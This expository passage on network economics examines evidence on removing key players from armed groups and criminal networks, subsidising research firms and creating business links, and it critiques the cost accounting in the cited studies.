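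In war, the effect of removing an armed group depends on whether the groups it is linked to are its allies or its enemies. In *Networks in Conflict*, König, Rohner and colleagues (2017) studied 80 armed groups in the Second Congo War and its aftermath, from 1998 to 2010. In their model, groups fight over a prize such as territory. A group fights harder when its enemies do, but it can fight less when its allies fight harder. Enemies' efforts therefore act as complements, and allies' efforts as substitutes.

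The study measured these effects using the weather that each group's allies and enemies faced, since weather affects how much a group fights. The estimates had the predicted signs, and fighting by neutral groups had no effect, which the model also predicts. This part of the theory has therefore been tested against data, but the effects of the policies come from simulation.

In the simulations, removing all foreign groups lowers fighting by 27% if alliances and enmities stay fixed, but by 41% if the remaining groups can change them. Arms embargoes that weaken groups without disarming them achieve little, because other groups fight more. Reconciling two enemies can achieve much more, sometimes preventing far more fighting than had taken place between the two. Like cutting a link between complements, reconciliation also lowers the activity of players further away.

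König and colleagues measure the welfare loss from the war by total fighting effort. This measure leaves out the cost of an embargo, a negotiation or a campaign to remove foreign troops. An embargo could still be worthwhile despite its smaller effect if it were cheap enough.

### Research subsidies and new links

The evidence on subsidies for firms also comes mainly from estimated models. In their paper on research networks, König, Liu and Zenou fitted a model to data on research alliances and company accounts, then compared a uniform subsidy per unit of research with subsidies chosen for each firm. Their planner counts the cost of the subsidies by subtracting the payments from welfare. But the planner has no fixed budget, and the two programmes can cost different amounts, so the comparison does not show how much a ministry would gain by targeting the same spending more closely.

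This distinction matters because the most influential firms, like the hub of the star, may also be the most expensive to subsidise. The study of subsidised collaborations by Hsieh, König and Liu comes closer to what a planner needs because it compares the welfare gain with the cost, but it is also a simulation on an estimated network. None of these studies tests Galeotti and colleagues' rule for spreading a budget over all players.

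Cai and Szeidl (2018), in *Interfirm Relationships and Business Performance*, tested the effect of new links by randomly assigning 2,820 young Chinese firms either to small groups whose managers met monthly for a year or to a comparison group without meetings. The meetings raised revenue by 8.1%, and the effects persisted a year after the meetings ended. Firms whose group happened to contain better peers grew more. Managers also shared useful business information, especially with non-competitors.

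This is good evidence that creating links can raise activity, but it does not show which links to buy. Each meeting connected a whole group at once, so the experiment cannot isolate the value of any one link. The higher revenue is also not a net gain, because it does not account for the cost of organising a year of meetings or the time managers spend attending them.

Kor and colleagues cite another attempt to create links as evidence that changing a network can improve welfare. This was a programme to encourage scientific collaboration, which Sciabolazza, Vacca and McCarty evaluated in 2020. A planner choosing between new links and subsidies would also need to know what the same money would have achieved if it had gone directly to the researchers, and that comparison is again missing.

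### How much more may a better target cost?

The Swedish estimates can show how large a difference in price would change the choice of target. The death of someone with many co-offenders prevented 3.88 offences a month, compared with 2.51 for someone with many offences and 1.19 for someone with few co-offenders. If removals by the police had the same effects, removing the person with many co-offenders would be better value unless it cost more than about 1.5 times as much as removing the person with many offences, or about 3.3 times as much as removing the person with few co-offenders.

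The earlier study allows a much smaller difference in cost. Its model predicts that removing the key player cuts crime by 38% in a network of average size. If removing the most active offender cuts it by 1.6 percentage points less, in line with the advantage observed across all networks, the key player is better value only when the removal costs at most 4% more. Convicting a well-connected gang leader could easily cost more than that, compared with convicting a reckless follower.

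Some published figures are unsuitable for such a calculation. Lindquist and colleagues estimate that removing an average offender would prevent 0.72 offences a month through spillovers alone. They assume that each direct co-offender would commit 0.216 fewer offences a month, the effect they found among people who had lost a co-offender. But those people were unusually active, and the average offender in the data commits only 0.17 offences a month. The assumed reduction is therefore larger than the number of offences the average co-offender commits.

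Lindquist and Zenou note that analysing data the police already hold costs relatively little. Finding a key player is therefore cheap, but the police must still pay for the intervention. Lindquist and Zenou suggest closer monitoring, a job, a place in adult education, or a rental contract in a better neighbourhood or another city. These measures would differ in price and in how often they succeed. Unlike an offender who dies, one who moves to another city may find new co-offenders there. To calculate the crime prevented per unit of money, the police would have to count any offences the person commits there as well as the cost of the move.
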